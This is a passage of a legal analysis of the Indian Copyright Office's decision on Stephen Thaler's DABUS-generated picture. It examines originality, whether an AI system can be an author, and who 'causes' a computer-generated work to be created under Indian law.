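Thaler replied that *Modak* did not make direct human effort a general condition of originality. He argued that the Registrar should ask only whether DABUS had generated the picture independently, without copying, and whether the picture showed a minimum of expressive creativity. His lawyers added that DABUS does not retrieve stored images, and that Thaler had supplied neither the picture's elements nor their arrangement.

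Hariharan, the amicus curiae, agreed with Thaler's conclusion that the picture was original. She argued that originality concerns the work as expressed, while authorship concerns the legal person to whom the Act attributes it, so a picture could be original even if DABUS could not be its author. She pointed to the picture's arrangement of colours, forms, tones and space, and said nobody had shown it to be a reproduction or the inevitable result of "a simple mechanical command". She added that the Registrar's own taste in art was irrelevant.

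Both relied on Section 2(d)(vi), which defines the author of a computer-generated work. They argued that if such works could never be original, none would have copyright, and the clause would apply to almost nothing.

Singhal, a research fellow at the National Law School of India University, offers a possible answer. She says Parliament was thinking of people who used computers as tools when it added the clause in 1994. The clause could then apply to their work and leave autonomous output unprotected. But someone who draws with a computer is already an artist, and so an author under the ordinary clause for artistic works. A separate clause makes more sense if Parliament expected some works to have no ordinary artist. Thaler and Hariharan seem to have the stronger argument, though it shows only that some computer-generated works can be original, not that this one is.

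### How the Registrar reached his finding

The Registrar began with *Modak*'s modest threshold. A work falls below it, he wrote, if its expression is too "commonplace, inevitable or mechanically predetermined".

He then applied this to the picture and, like Hariharan, found a particular arrangement of forms, colours, tones and spatial relationships. According to Thaler, nobody had given DABUS the finished image, and the process would not necessarily reproduce something from the training material.

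Next he separated originality from authorship. He wrote that Section 13 concerns the character of the work, while Section 2(d)(vi) identifies the person who counts as its author. He said it would be wrong to treat the computer as "the legal bearer of creativity" or to insist that the author must have "manually selected every expressive element".

To connect the two provisions, he looked at the process as a whole. He held that the absence of human intervention at the last computational stage "does not, by itself, defeat originality" if a legally recognised person supplies and curates the inputs, then configures and starts a non-trivial process that produces an expressive work.

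On the Office's remaining point, about statistics, the Registrar replied that pattern recognition describes how a computer produced a picture but does not settle whether the picture is copied, commonplace or lacking in creative character. He therefore decided the objection in Thaler's favour.

He first wrote that the expression must originate "independently from the author" and show skill, judgment and creative effort, but two paragraphs later he required "independently generated" expression with a non-trivial "expressive character". A picture with no author could meet the second version but not the first, which requires an author who did something skilful.

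He also quoted only the passage from *Modak* about the additions that failed. He left out the passage about paragraphs, although the Supreme Court explained there what made an addition original enough.

### The limits of the finding

The Registrar made his finding "for the limited purpose of the present registration proceedings" and on the material Thaler had supplied. He declined to rule on AI-assisted work in general because the amount and kind of human involvement can vary by system and by work. An artist who makes a picture with a commercial image generator can cite the decision, but would still have to explain what they contributed.

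The Registrar found that the picture was "not shown to reproduce any identified pre-existing work", not that it was free of copying. That is a sensible standard for a registry, which cannot search every image, but it depends on what the applicant discloses. The Registrar described no search for similar pictures and no comparison with the photographs that Thaler had fed to DABUS.

Thaler took the photographs himself, so a close resemblance to one of them would not infringe anyone else's copyright. But he would then have to show what the new picture added, much as Eastern Book Company had to show what its editors added to the judgments. If he sued someone for copying the picture, the defendant could ask to see the photographs.

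### Whose skill and judgment?

Singhal argued in May 2026, three months before the decision, that nobody can establish originality by examining an output alone. She described originality as a relation between an author and a work, which requires the author to have originated the work and exercised skill and judgment in making it.

With human work, people rarely notice that "not copied" and "originated from the author" are separate requirements, because a painting that the painter did not copy must have come from the painter. With AI output, ruling out copying does not show that the work came from any particular author. There is also nobody whose skill and judgment a court could examine. Singhal accepts that one could name the user or the developer, but calls any such candidate "a reconstruction".

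*Modak* gives her argument considerable support. The Supreme Court protected the paragraphing by Eastern Book Company's editors because they had to read and understand the text to decide where the breaks should go. A program that inserted breaks at random might happen to produce an identical version, but it would not have read or understood anything.

Other parts of *Modak*, however, concern the finished work. The Supreme Court also said that an edited judgment must have some "quality or character" that the raw text lacks, and that the variation must be substantive. A court could apply those requirements by comparing the two texts, without knowing who made them. The Registrar therefore had a basis in *Modak* for focusing on the finished picture, but he used only part of what the Supreme Court said.

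His passage about curated inputs partly answers Singhal. She was writing about works made "without meaningful human creative input", and he did not accept that the picture was one of them. Thaler had chosen what DABUS learned from, and had configured and started it, so a court can examine Thaler's relation to the work.

The Registrar said the picture was original because of its "particular visual composition", but Thaler's contribution was to choose the inputs and set up the machine. The problem is that the Registrar never said the creativity in the composition came from Thaler's skill in choosing inputs, only that the lack of human intervention at the end was not fatal. In *Modak*, by contrast, the editors who exercised the judgment also made the paragraphs, and their employer got protection for those paragraphs but not for the rest of the text.

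A photographer's work suggests how Thaler might have linked his own choices to the picture. Someone who leaves a motion-triggered camera beside a forest path does not choose the moment or the animal's pose, but does choose the place, the angle and the lens, and those choices are visible in the photograph. If Thaler's choices were similarly visible in the picture, for example because the tunnel and the tracks came from his photographs, a court could reasonably call the composition partly his. The Registrar would have had to look at his photographs to reach that conclusion.

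In *Originality Without Authorship*, written after the decision, Nanda and Subramanian start from the machine instead. Both are law students at Singhal's university. They praise the Registrar for treating originality, authorship and ownership separately, whereas American courts decided Thaler's case on the lack of a human author. But they ask whether *Modak*'s "discernment, and choice" can describe random variation inside a computer, or whether those words require human judgment.

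Random variation alone would hardly count as creativity. A kaleidoscope produces patterns that nobody predetermined, yet it exercises no discernment. The Registrar's point that the picture was not "predetermined" is therefore weaker than it looks.

In Thaler's six-stage account, DABUS varies its patterns, but it also detects promising ones and reinforces those that cross a threshold. This is a kind of selection, which is closer to choice than noise is. Whether it amounts to judgment depends largely on where the standard for selection came from.

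A person set part of that standard by installing the zone-plate "hot button" that Imagination Engines describes. The Registrar's summary of the evidence omits the hot button, though it is probably the best available evidence of human choice in how DABUS selected the picture. It would have strengthened the finding of originality but weakened Thaler's case for naming DABUS as the author.

Nanda and Subramanian also warn against treating a "black box" system's output as a sign of creative agency just because nobody can explain it. The makers of such a system can describe its inputs, design and output, but cannot fully explain why a particular result emerged. The Registrar avoided this mistake because he credited DABUS with no creativity of its own, but that makes it more important to say whose creativity he had found.

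The outcome was probably right for this picture if Thaler's preparation counts as skill and judgment, because the threshold for originality is low and he did a good deal of work. The outcome is much harder to defend if DABUS made the picture as autonomously as he claims. He needs to have contributed enough for the picture to be original, but his argument for naming DABUS depends on his having contributed very little to the picture's composition.

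### Earlier Indian cases

No Indian court appears to have decided whether a work made without human intervention can be original. The closest earlier case is the Delhi High Court's *Navigators Logistics Ltd. v. Kashif Qureshi & Ors* (2018), in which a freight company accused former employees of taking its customer list. Bar and Bench reported the decision as a ruling that a "mechanically compiled" database has no copyright, which makes the case sound directly relevant.

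In the judgment, Justice Rajiv Sahai Endlaw rejected the company's claim to copyright in its customer list because the company had not explained what skill went into compiling the list or named the employee who wrote it. He held that a company could not itself be the author, and said the missing author was enough on its own to defeat the claim. He also remarked that his smartphone had generated a list of his clients' numbers from the contacts he entered, and that he had never considered the list a literary work or himself its author. But he did not reject the company's claim on the ground that a computer had made its list.

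Singhal could draw some support from this, since it suggests that a court needs to know who the author is before it can find copyright. Thaler could also draw some support, because Justice Endlaw noted that Delhi judges had asked for more creativity from works derived from existing material than from primary works. If the picture counts as a primary work, it has to meet only the lower standard.

Neither should rely on it heavily. In the Delhi High Court's *Navigators Logistics Ltd v. Kashif Qureshi & Ors* (2024), two judges disagreed with Justice Endlaw's conclusion that the company had no case to take to trial. SpicyIP's *Revisiting Trade Secrets in the Light of the Delhi High Court's Decision* (2025) explains that they ruled for the company on procedural grounds, because a court cannot weigh the evidence or merits at that early stage. The 2018 dismissal therefore no longer stands, and its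 remarks on copyright carry much less authority.

A more recent case, the Delhi High Court's *Tarun Chaudhary & Anr. v. Kuldeep Meena & Ors* (2026), deals with AI directly. The plaintiffs sued over a Hindi song, "Teri Yaadon Ki Chadar Odhe". A person wrote the lyrics, and Suno, an AI music generator, produced the music. One of the plaintiffs had bought the song in January 2026 and held a Copyright Office registration certificate for it.

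One defendant pointed out that Suno's terms of service do not guarantee any copyright in its output. He argued that if the seller never had copyright in the song, the buyer could not have acquired it. Google, another defendant, cited Thaler's defeat in the United States but acknowledged that the American case concerned output with no human input.

The judge was Justice Gedela, who made the April order in Thaler's case two weeks later. On 25 March he said that Section 2(d)(vi) appeared to apply, but that it was "not clear" whether the plaintiff could assert copyright in the song. He added the Registrar as a defendant and declined to grant a temporary injunction at that stage. The certificate did not persuade him that the song had copyright, even though a person had written its words.

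## Can an AI system be an author under Indian law?

According to the Registrar, an AI system cannot be an author under the Act as it stands. Section 2(d)(vi) makes a "person" the author of a computer-generated work, and he held that DABUS is not a person. Thaler made six arguments for entering DABUS as the author. Several of them show that a "person" need not be human, but none shows that something without legal personality can be an author, and Thaler accepted partway through the case that DABUS has no legal personality.

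### Companies and films

The Act does not define "person", so Thaler's lawyers turned to the General Clauses Act, 1897, which supplies default meanings for words in Indian statutes. Under the definition Singhal quotes, "person" includes "any company or association or body of individuals, whether incorporated or not". The word "includes" leaves the list open, and Thaler argued that nothing in the Copyright Act limits "person" to human beings.

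The 1897 definitions are defaults and do not apply if there is "anything repugnant in the subject or context" (lawx.in, *Section 3 of The General Clauses Act, 1897*). The Registrar did not discuss them in his findings, but his general answer covers them. He wrote that wherever the Copyright Act refers to a person, it means one the law already recognises, either a human being or, where the statute permits, a juristic person such as a company.

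Singhal reads the 1897 definition in the same way. "Person" can extend slightly beyond strict legal personality, because an unincorporated club is a "body of individuals" but usually has no legal personality separate from its members. Unlike DABUS, though, a club has members who can sign contracts and be sued.

Thaler next pointed to film companies, which can be authors under Section 2(d)(v) as producers of films. He cited the Copyright Office's manual on films and a 2018 case, *Thiagarajan Kumararaja v. Capital Film Works*.

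The Registrar replied that each clause of Section 2(d) covers its own kind of work and reflects its own policy. Directors, writers, editors and composers all contribute to a film, and Parliament chose the producer as the author because the producer conceives the project, raises the money and hires the crew. He refused to apply that reasoning to computer-generated works.

This reply would be weak on its own. But according to the footnotes in the Indian Copyright Office's text of the Act, the present clause on films, the clause on computer-generated works and the definition of "producer" all come from the same 1994 amending law. It would be odd if Parliament had used "person" in two senses in one amendment.

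Thaler's lawyers made a version of this argument. They relied on *Raghubans Narain Singh v. Uttar Pradesh Government*, a Supreme Court decision reported in 1967, for the rule that a word should ordinarily keep the same meaning throughout a statute. If "person" includes a company in the film clause, they said, it cannot mean only a human being in the next one.

The Registrar accepted the rule but used it to reject their argument. In the Indian Copyright Office's August decision, he wrote that "person" must keep "the same legal meaning and not merely the same grammatical meaning". A film company was already a legal person before it produced anything, and Section 2(d)(v) only made it an author. If "person" means the same in Section 2(d)(vi), it includes companies but not DABUS. This answer is convincing. It also suggests that a company could be the author of a computer-generated work, though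 he did not have to decide that.

### The Hindu deity

Thaler's side also compared DABUS to a Hindu deity, whose idol can be a juristic person and acts in law through a human manager called a shebait. By this analogy, software could perhaps be a juristic person too, presumably with Thaler as its manager. His lawyers do not seem to have pressed this argument in the end, but the Registrar answered it.

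He objected to the comparison because an entity must be a legal person before anyone can represent it. A child is a legal person before a guardian sues on its behalf, and a company exists before its directors act for it. A shebait can represent the idol because the law already recognised the idol as a person, but appointing somebody to act for DABUS would not make it one.

The idol is still a better precedent for Thaler than the company in one respect, because judges rather than Parliament developed the idol's legal status. The Registrar did not want to create "a new class of technological juristic persons through administrative interpretation", and that objection would not apply in quite the same way to a court.

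The comparison also fails because the idol's legal status serves a different purpose. Courts treat an idol as a person largely so that property given to it has an owner. Thaler wants to own the copyright himself, with DABUS owning nothing. Making DABUS a person would not solve any ownership problem he has, and it would create a new one because DABUS could then have its own claim to the copyright.

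### The minister's statement

On 9 February 2024 the Indian government said it had no plans to amend the Act to cover AI-generated content, because existing law was "well-equipped" to protect such works, according to PTI's *No proposal to create separate IPRs for AI generated content*. Som Parkash, a junior commerce minister, was replying in writing to two Congress members of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's Parliament.

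Thaler presented this as an official interpretation of the Act. He invoked *contemporanea expositio*, the principle that courts give weight to officials' understanding of a statute but are not bound by it.

The Registrar saw no conflict between the minister's reply and his own reading. He wrote that existing law can protect AI-generated works because Section 2(d)(vi) already treats the person who causes such a work to be created as its author. The minister had not suggested that a machine could be an author, and a minister's answer cannot change a statute in any case.

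The Registrar could have gone further. Tax Management India's *Existing IPR regime well-equipped to protect AI generated works* (2024) reproduces the government's press release, which refers to "works created by legal persons". The Registrar quoted this phrase without comment, although it directly weakens Thaler's case. The principle Thaler invoked is also an awkward fit, because its Latin name means "contemporaneous explanation" and the minister was writing thirty years after Parliament passed the clause.

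Much of the reply concerned the use of copyrighted works rather than AI authorship. Music Business Worldwide's *AI developers must get authorization to use copyrighted materials, India’s government declares* reported it mainly as a statement that commercial users of generative AI need permission for the copyrighted works they use, unless an exception applies. SpicyIP's *Union Minister of State for Commerce and Industry clarifies current IPR regime* (2024) likewise said the questions were about infringement. Parkash was probably not thinking about whether a machine could be an author.

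### What Thaler conceded

In June 2026 the Indian Copyright Office asked Thaler to name the legal principle that makes software a juristic person, and to explain how DABUS could own, enforce and assign copyright. He had earlier argued that DABUS could be an artificial person, like a company or a deity. The Office records that during the proceedings he "expressly accepted" that he was not asking for DABUS to be recognised as one. He also accepted that DABUS cannot own property, enforce rights, assign copyright or bear legal obligations.

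The August decision does not give Thaler's reasons, but he probably had little choice, because he could cite no Indian statute or judgment that treats software as a person. Success would also have hurt him, because the copyright would have belonged first to DABUS, and his claim rested on owning the system as property.

The concession also matched what his representative had long argued. In *Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a submission to the US Patent and Trademark Office, Abbott (2019) wrote that an AI "should clearly not own copyright", because machines have no legal personality and cannot own property. In a draft chapter attached to the submission, he said there were reasons against legal personhood for machines.

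This left Thaler asking for DABUS to be named in the author column only to record where the picture came from, "without treating DABUS as a juristic person under the general law". The examples of the company and the deity no longer supported his case, because the law treats both as persons. He now needed "person" in Section 2(d)(vi) to cover something he agreed was not a person in law.

Thaler's lawyers proposed a "functional" reading, in which the word refers to whatever directly produced the work. But that reading replaces Parliament's phrase "the person who causes" with "whatever causes". Hariharan, the amicus curiae, added that he could not treat DABUS as able to be an author but unable to hold the rights an author ordinarily has.

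By Thaler's own account, a computer generated the picture, so the clause for computer-generated works applies rather than the ordinary clause for artistic works. The ordinary clause might have helped him, since it makes "the artist" the author and doesn't use the word "person".

Thaler's other remaining argument was that naming only him in the register would be misleading. He said it would suggest that he had made the image himself and give him full credit for a picture he may not have had the skill to make. He also said it would put AI output on the same footing as human art. The Registrar called this concern "understandable as a matter of policy", but held that the register must record what the Act requires, not what an applicant considers more informative.

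The problem is also smaller than Thaler suggests. Under Section 2(d)(vi), "author" is a legal label for the person who caused a work to be created. Registering Thaler as the author would not mean that he composed the picture, just as naming a company as a film's author does not mean that the company shot it. Still, many people who consult the register would read "author" in its everyday sense. A note saying that DABUS generated the picture would prevent that misunderstanding without making DABUS the author. The Registrar left open whether the register could include such a note.

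### Does an author have to be human?

Other parts of the Act also seem to assume an author who can hold rights. In the Indian Copyright Office's text:

- Section 22 protects an artistic work published in its author's lifetime until sixty years after the author's death, counted from the start of the following year.
- Section 57, on moral rights, protects an author against changes that would harm "his honour or reputation".
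- Sections 18 and 19 let an owner assign copyright in a signed document.
- Section 21 lets an author give up copyright by notice to the Registrar or the public.

Thaler could switch DABUS off, copy it and start it again, so nobody could say when the sixty years of copyright that follow an author's death would begin. DABUS also has no reputation to protect and cannot sign a document.

Thaler's proposal to own the copyright himself would at best settle who holds the economic rights. An author keeps the moral rights even after assigning the copyright. If DABUS were the author, the moral rights would belong to a machine, and nobody could exercise them.

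Singhal takes this structural argument further and concludes that the Act as a whole is "structured around a human author". She notes that under Section 16, copyright exists only where a statute provides for it. The exclusive rights in Section 14 presuppose somebody who can exercise them. Copyright is meant to encourage people to create, which a machine doesn't need. Section 57 protects a personal bond between author and work, and in her view that protection has been perpetual since a 2012 amendment. The Act also has special terms for several kinds of work but none for AI output, from which she infers that such output has no copyright.

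Her reasons don't all support the same conclusion. Licensing a picture or suing an infringer requires legal personality, which companies have. Singhal herself writes that the Act assumes a rights-holder who is "either a natural person or a juristic person". She also says that the Act accommodates non-human owners but not non-human authors, which is hard to reconcile with film companies being authors. Even Section 57 gives its rights to "the author of a work", which on its face includes a film's producer, and a company has a reputation to protect, though perhaps not honour.

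Section 22 is harder to reconcile with a non-human author, because it sets the ordinary term of copyright at the author's life plus sixty years. Companies don't die, and the Act allows for this by counting the term from publication for films, sound recordings and works first owned by the government or a public undertaking. It has no such rule for computer-generated works, so the ordinary term applies to them. If a company were the author of one, the copyright would have no clear end.

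British law has a similar clause on computer-generated works but avoids this problem because, as Abbott notes, their copyright lasts for fifty years from the end of the year of creation. India's Parliament adopted its rule on authorship without a fixed term, so it either expected the author to be human or overlooked the difficulty.

Section 22 is the best evidence that the author of a computer-generated work must be human. If Thaler is the author, the section can be applied without difficulty, and his copyright would last for his life plus sixty years. Singhal's inference that AI output has no copyright holds only if no human counts as its author.

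The structural argument shows fairly conclusively that an author must be a legal person, but less clearly that an author of art or writing must be human. The 2018 customer-list judgment held that a company could not be an author, but it now carries little authority.

In its May objections, the Office assumed that an author must be human, but in August the Registrar required only that the author be a legal person. Both tests exclude DABUS. The difference would matter to, for example, an animation studio whose staff use an image generator. If an author must be human, the studio has to identify an employee as the author and claim the copyright as that person's employer. If a legal person is enough, the studio might claim to be the author itself.

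### "Academic" or decisive?

The August decision is inconsistent about how much personhood matters. In paragraph 128 the Registrar wrote that, because DABUS did not cause the picture to be created, the question whether it is a person "becomes academic and need not be determined". But in his conclusions in paragraph 189, he held that the law recognises DABUS neither as a human being nor as a juristic person, and he refused to enter it as author. He said there that Thaler had met the test of causation, but did not mention that DABUS had failed it.

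The two passages can be partly reconciled. After the words "in any event", paragraph 128 adds that DABUS lacks the legal attributes of a person and that Thaler had not argued otherwise. Judges often decide a case on one ground and add a second in case the first is wrong, but here the second became the formal conclusion.

If the decision rested on personhood, Thaler would lose even if he persuaded a court that DABUS had caused the picture. Otherwise, he could argue that nobody has properly decided the point. Either way, his concession leaves him little room to argue. Intepat's reading is that the decision does not settle whether AI in general can have legal personality, which seems right, since by the end nobody was arguing that it can.

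The Registrar wrote that whether to extend personhood or authorship to autonomous AI is a policy decision "strictly reserved for Parliament", and Hariharan had urged the same. His position is plainly correct for an official who administers the Act. Even a court with more freedom might hesitate, because someone would have to decide how long a machine's copyright lasts, who exercises its moral rights and who pays if its picture infringes another artist's work.

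### The case for naming machines

If Parliament took up the question, it would find the best case for change in Abbott's writing. His case does not depend on machines having interests of their own, and Abbott (2026) writes in *If AI does 99% of the work* that copyright for works made using AI "isn't about protecting a machine". He argues for "AI legal neutrality", which The Breaker's *AI challenges traditional concepts of human exceptionality* explains as basing legal outcomes on behaviour, whether a human or a machine is responsible for it.

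In his 2019 submission, he proposed that the law should name an AI system as the author of a work, and give the copyright to the system's owner, if the system would count as the author were it a natural person. *When machines create* (Abbott and Rothman, 2025) calls such systems "functional authors".

Abbott argues that the people around the machine often haven't done what the law normally expects of an author or inventor. An inventor's teachers and parents are not inventors, and telling somebody else to solve a problem does not usually make you one either. Taking credit for a machine's work doesn't harm the machine, but it devalues the title of author for people who create things themselves. The machine's developers could still take pride in its work, as a supervisor does in a doctoral student's later work.

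He also argues that refusing to name machines as authors encourages people to lie. In the United States, an applicant who admits that a machine made a valuable work loses the copyright, while one who claims to have made it will probably keep it, because the computer cannot dispute the claim. According to Abbott, lawyers advised some of the earliest applicants for patents on computer-generated inventions to list themselves as the inventors.

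His last argument is that copyright in a machine's output makes the machine more valuable, which gives the people who build and own it a financial incentive, even though the machine itself doesn't respond to money.

The economic argument supports copyright in AI-generated works, but it does not show that the machine should be their author. On the Registrar's reading, India can already give Thaler the copyright under his own name. The argument about lying is also weaker in India than in the United States, because a person who causes a computer-generated work to be created can say so openly and still claim it.

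The argument about credit is the strongest of the three. The register might list both a painter and a person who typed one sentence into an image generator as authors, which seems unfair to the painter. But a compulsory label for AI-generated works would distinguish them just as well, without giving moral rights to a machine.

The philosopher Moruzzi, in *Big Tech is wrong*, an essay that opens with Thaler's picture, argues that authorship requires agency, responsibility and expression, and that today's AI systems have none of them. Expression is a doubtful requirement in Indian law, since a film company can be an author without expressing anything of its own. Responsibility fits better, because the Act defines a producer partly by "responsibility for making the work", and somebody has to answer for a work that copies or defames. If the machine's owner is always the one who answers for it,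 listing the machine as author has little legal effect.

In his chapter, Abbott also suggested that British businesses should, at least for an interim period, identify a natural person as author or inventor where possible, because naming a machine might endanger their rights in other countries. In his Indian application, Thaler named his AI system as the author.

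## Who "causes" a computer-generated work "to be created"?

The Registrar held that Thaler caused "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" to be created and so could be its author under Section 2(d)(vi), although Thaler had argued that DABUS caused it. This part of the August decision matters most to people who use ordinary AI tools, because anyone who claims a computer-generated work has to meet the same test. The result is sensible in Thaler's case, but the Registrar explained "causes" in two different ways, which in other cases can lead to different authors or to none.

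### A clause nobody debated

Parliament added the clause in 1994, in a general overhaul of the Act that the government had been working on since 1987. A joint committee of both houses examined the bill for about a year. When the lower house took up the bill on 11 May, Kumari Selja, the deputy minister in charge, said the bill responded to developments in "radio, satellite, computer and digital technologies" (Lok Sabha, 1994). She added that India was a major software producer and had to protect the people who made the software.

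No member who spoke mentioned computer-generated works. They discussed unauthorised Indian editions of Taslima Nasreen's books and the copyright in Rabindranath Tagore's writings. George Fernandes, a former industry minister, came closest to asking who counts as an author. He complained that officials write politicians' speeches while the politicians' families collect the royalties, and asked who owned the speeches he had given in office. Selja replied that individual speeches belong to the speaker.

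The house then approved the new definitions after two small corrections to their wording. Two days later the upper house passed the bill without debate, according to the Rajya Sabha's *The Copyright (Amendment) Bill, 1994* (1994).

These debates don't show what Parliament meant by "causes". Singhal calls it anachronistic to apply the clause to autonomous output because she thinks Parliament had only tools in mind. Her view is plausible given the technology of the time, but she cites no speech or report to support it. Outlook India's *Highlights Of The New Copyright Act*, a summary from when the changes took effect in 1995, lists "adequate protection of computer generated works" among their proclaimed aims, but doesn't specify which kinds of works were meant. The joint committee's papers are more likely to explain this, since the committee went through the bill clause by clause.

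The wording of the amendment is more helpful. CaseMine's *Copyright (Amendment) Act, 1994* (1994) shows that Parliament replaced two clauses that had made the owner of a completed film its author and the owner of the original plate the author of a record. The new clauses name the "producer" of a film or sound recording, and the person who "causes" a computer-generated work to be created. Since Parliament was removing owners from the definition of "author", it probably did not intend owning a computer to be enough to make someone the author of its output. The Registrar reached the same conclusion without mentioning this history.

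### Upstream and immediate causes

Thaler's lawyers asked the Registrar to trace how the picture was made and identify what had determined its final form. According to the Indian Copyright Office's record, they called Thaler the "antecedent or upstream cause" and DABUS the "immediate and operative cause", and argued that the immediate cause should be the author. Someone who lends a painter a studio and buys the paint similarly helps bring a painting into existence without being its author.

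The grammar of the clause counts against them, however. A person who causes a house to be built is usually not the builder. Parliament wrote "causes the work to be created", not "creates the work", which allows one party to create the work and another to cause its creation. Thaler's reading would remove that distinction, because DABUS would cause the work to be created simply by creating it.

Thaler also weakened this argument when he claimed to own the copyright as the person "through whose arrangements, the work came into existence". It is hard to see how making those arrangements differs from causing the work to be created.

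Hariharan, the amicus curiae, replied that authorship is a legal question, which nobody can answer just by working out which machine did what. The clause concerns who caused the "work" to be created, which Hariharan distinguished from what produced the final output. In Hariharan's view, the author is the legal person who "conceived, configured, deployed or otherwise caused the generative process to occur". This description is so broad that someone who merely typed a prompt into a commercial image generator could say they had deployed it.

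Hariharan also compared the picture to a book. Researchers, editors, typists and publishers contribute to a book, but only the person who conceived it and put it into words is its author. The Registrar adopted this comparison, but it doesn't help much because a book's author writes the words and a typist copies them, whereas DABUS, on Thaler's account, composed the picture. Oddly, the Registrar also described a book's author as the person "whose main idea went into the creation of the work", although he had relied earlier in the decision on the rule that copyright protects expression, not ideas.

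### The Registrar's test

The Registrar agreed with Thaler that the inquiry is "necessarily causal". But in paragraph 91 he said it concerns "legally attributable causation", which cannot be settled just by identifying the last step in the process. Courts often look for causes this way. If an automatic gate closes on a visitor's car, a court will ask who installed and set the gate, even though the gate did the damage with nobody beside it.

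Paragraphs 91 to 114 and 127 together give roughly this test:

1. The author is the person who brings about the work, or is responsible for its coming into existence (paragraph 97).
2. That person's acts must have a sufficient connection with the particular work. Owning, designing or developing the computer system is not enough (paragraph 98).
3. The person can still be the author if a computer carried out the final step (paragraph 108).
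4. The system's autonomy makes no difference if it was operating within a design, purpose and settings that the person had established (paragraph 111).
5. The connection must be "legally meaningful". It is not enough to find a human being somewhere in the work's history (paragraph 127).

Without the second point, the company behind a popular image generator could claim to be the author of every picture its customers made. The Registrar repeated the point in paragraph 165, where he rejected Thaler's argument that owning DABUS made him the owner of the copyright.

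He was less clear about how close the connection has to be. In paragraph 108 he rejected Thaler's division of causes into "upstream" and "immediate" ones, because the Act does not use those terms. But he had just written that Thaler's role was "not remote" and had an "immediate nexus" with the picture. In paragraph 127 he required "proximate and material arrangements" and said that being "upstream from an autonomous chain of generation" is not enough to make someone the author.

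The word "arrangements" is not in the Indian clause either. It probably comes from British law, which gives the copyright to whoever made the "arrangements" necessary for the work (Goold 2021, *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works*).

### Oscar Wilde and *Malcolm X*

To describe the kind of person he was looking for, the Registrar used two American cases that Hariharan had cited.

In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), a company that had copied Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde argued that a photograph was a mechanical record and had no author. The US Supreme Court held that Sarony was the author, even though a camera had formed the image, because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. The judges borrowed phrases from English cases that described an author as the "effective cause" of a picture or its "inventive or master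 mind".

In *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), Jefri Aalmuhammed claimed to be a co-author of Spike Lee's film *Malcolm X*. He was a consultant on Islam who had suggested changes to the script and advised the actors. A federal appeals court accepted that he had contributed a great deal, but held that he was not an author because he never controlled the film as a whole.

The Registrar took from these cases the idea that an author is someone who "conceived, superintended and exercised ultimate creative control over the work as a whole". He added in paragraph 106 that the cases were not binding and that he used them only to distinguish the instrument that produces a work from the person responsible for it.

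*Burrow-Giles* supports that limited point well, since Sarony was the author of an image that a machine had formed. But the case is hard to reconcile with the finding about Thaler, because Sarony won on the ground that he had decided what the photograph would look like, and Thaler says he made no such decision.

*Aalmuhammed* is further from the facts of Thaler's case. The judges had to decide which of several people counted as authors, and they had no reason to consider a work whose result nobody controlled. A strict version of their test could even exclude Thaler. His photographs and texts are a little like the consultant's suggestions, in that they were valuable but he did not decide what became of them.

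### What made Thaler the author

In paragraph 107 the Registrar listed what Thaler had done, on Thaler's own account. He had:

- conceived and created DABUS
- configured it
- taken and supplied the photographs
- selected the words and sentences
- written the descriptions that linked the words to the photographs
- started the process that led to this picture.

No other person had done any of this. In paragraph 112 the Registrar added that DABUS had not designed itself, set its own purpose, chosen its training method, supplied its own inputs or decided that the picture should be made and published. He concluded that Thaler was the person who caused the picture to be created, "although DABUS performed the immediate computational generation".

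Together, these facts make a good case for Thaler, but some count for much less than others under the Registrar's test. Creating and configuring DABUS connects Thaler to everything the system produces, and under paragraph 98 that connection is not enough. The photographs and texts are more closely connected to the picture, but his lawyers described them as training material, so they may have contributed equally to other pictures.

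Only the last item concerns this picture alone, and the Registrar did not describe how Thaler started the process. He could have pressed a key that morning or left DABUS running for weeks. The difference matters because Thaler has said elsewhere that DABUS keeps combining what it has learned when nobody is using it. The decision also omits the zone-plate "hot button", which would have been better evidence of a connection with this picture.

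The finding was still easy to make, because Thaler had done all the human work. Intepat reads it as depending on all of his acts together, and warns that it doesn't make a system's developer, owner or operator the author of every output. That reading seems right. If one company had built DABUS, another had trained it and a third party had started it, the Registrar would have had to decide which contribution mattered most, and he gave little indication of how he would have decided.

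### Mastermind or initiator?

Nanda and Subramanian argue that the Registrar set one standard and applied another. He described the author as a "mastermind", someone with creative control over the work, and then found that Thaler qualified because he was its "initiator". Someone who starts a process does not necessarily control the resulting picture. Nanda and Subramanian would ask who exercised creative control over the particular work's expressive elements, such as its composition and colours.

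The decision contains support for both readings:

| Paragraph | The Registrar's description of the author | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | Person who "brings about, or is responsible for" the work's existence | Initiator |
| 102 | Person with "ultimate creative control" | Mastermind |
| 103 | Person who "determines its creative direction" | Mastermind |
| 108 | "The initiator of the work" | Initiator |
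| 111 | Person who "designed and initiated that process" | Initiator |
| 113 | Person who caused the process "to be brought into operation", and also "the mastermind" | Both |
| 127 | Person who exercised "such creative control" and made "proximate and material arrangements" | Mastermind |

Paragraph 113 supports the criticism most clearly. There, the Registrar described someone who starts a process and is responsible for the outcome, then in the next sentence called that person the mastermind, as if the two descriptions meant the same thing.

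He anticipated part of the problem. In paragraph 105 he wrote that phrases such as "creative control" and "effective cause" are not "additional statutory requirements" but "descriptive aids" for finding the person whose acts have a "sufficiently direct and substantial relationship" to the creation of the work. On this view, creative control is good evidence that someone caused a work, but a person without it might still be the author. In paragraph 127, however, he wrote that "what must be identified" is the person who exercised such control, which is hard to read as treating control as only an aid.

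The strict mastermind reading is also inconsistent with the result. If an author has to control the picture's composition, and Thaler did not, then the picture has no author, yet the Registrar found that it has one. He had already written in paragraph 46 that the author need not have "manually selected every expressive element". He probably meant control over the process, including its inputs, settings and purpose, and Thaler had plenty of that. If so, the American cases were a poor choice, because Sarony also controlled the image itself.

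The Act also provides a good reason to prefer something closer to the initiator reading. If Section 2(d)(vi) required control over composition and colours, it would add very little to the ordinary clause for artistic works, which already covers artists who draw with a computer.

The neighbouring clause on films also supports this, although the Registrar refused to apply it. He described a person who initiates a work and is responsible for it, which is very close to the Act's definition of a film producer, who need not choose any of the shots. But Parliament wrote both clauses in the same amendment and could have used the same words if it had wanted the same test, which weakens the comparison.

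The Registrar was inconsistent about how the clauses of Section 2(d) relate. In paragraph 121 he called each clause "self-contained". But in paragraph 87 he wrote that, for every category of work, the Act defines the author as the person who "caused the work to be created", a phrase Parliament used only for computer-generated works.

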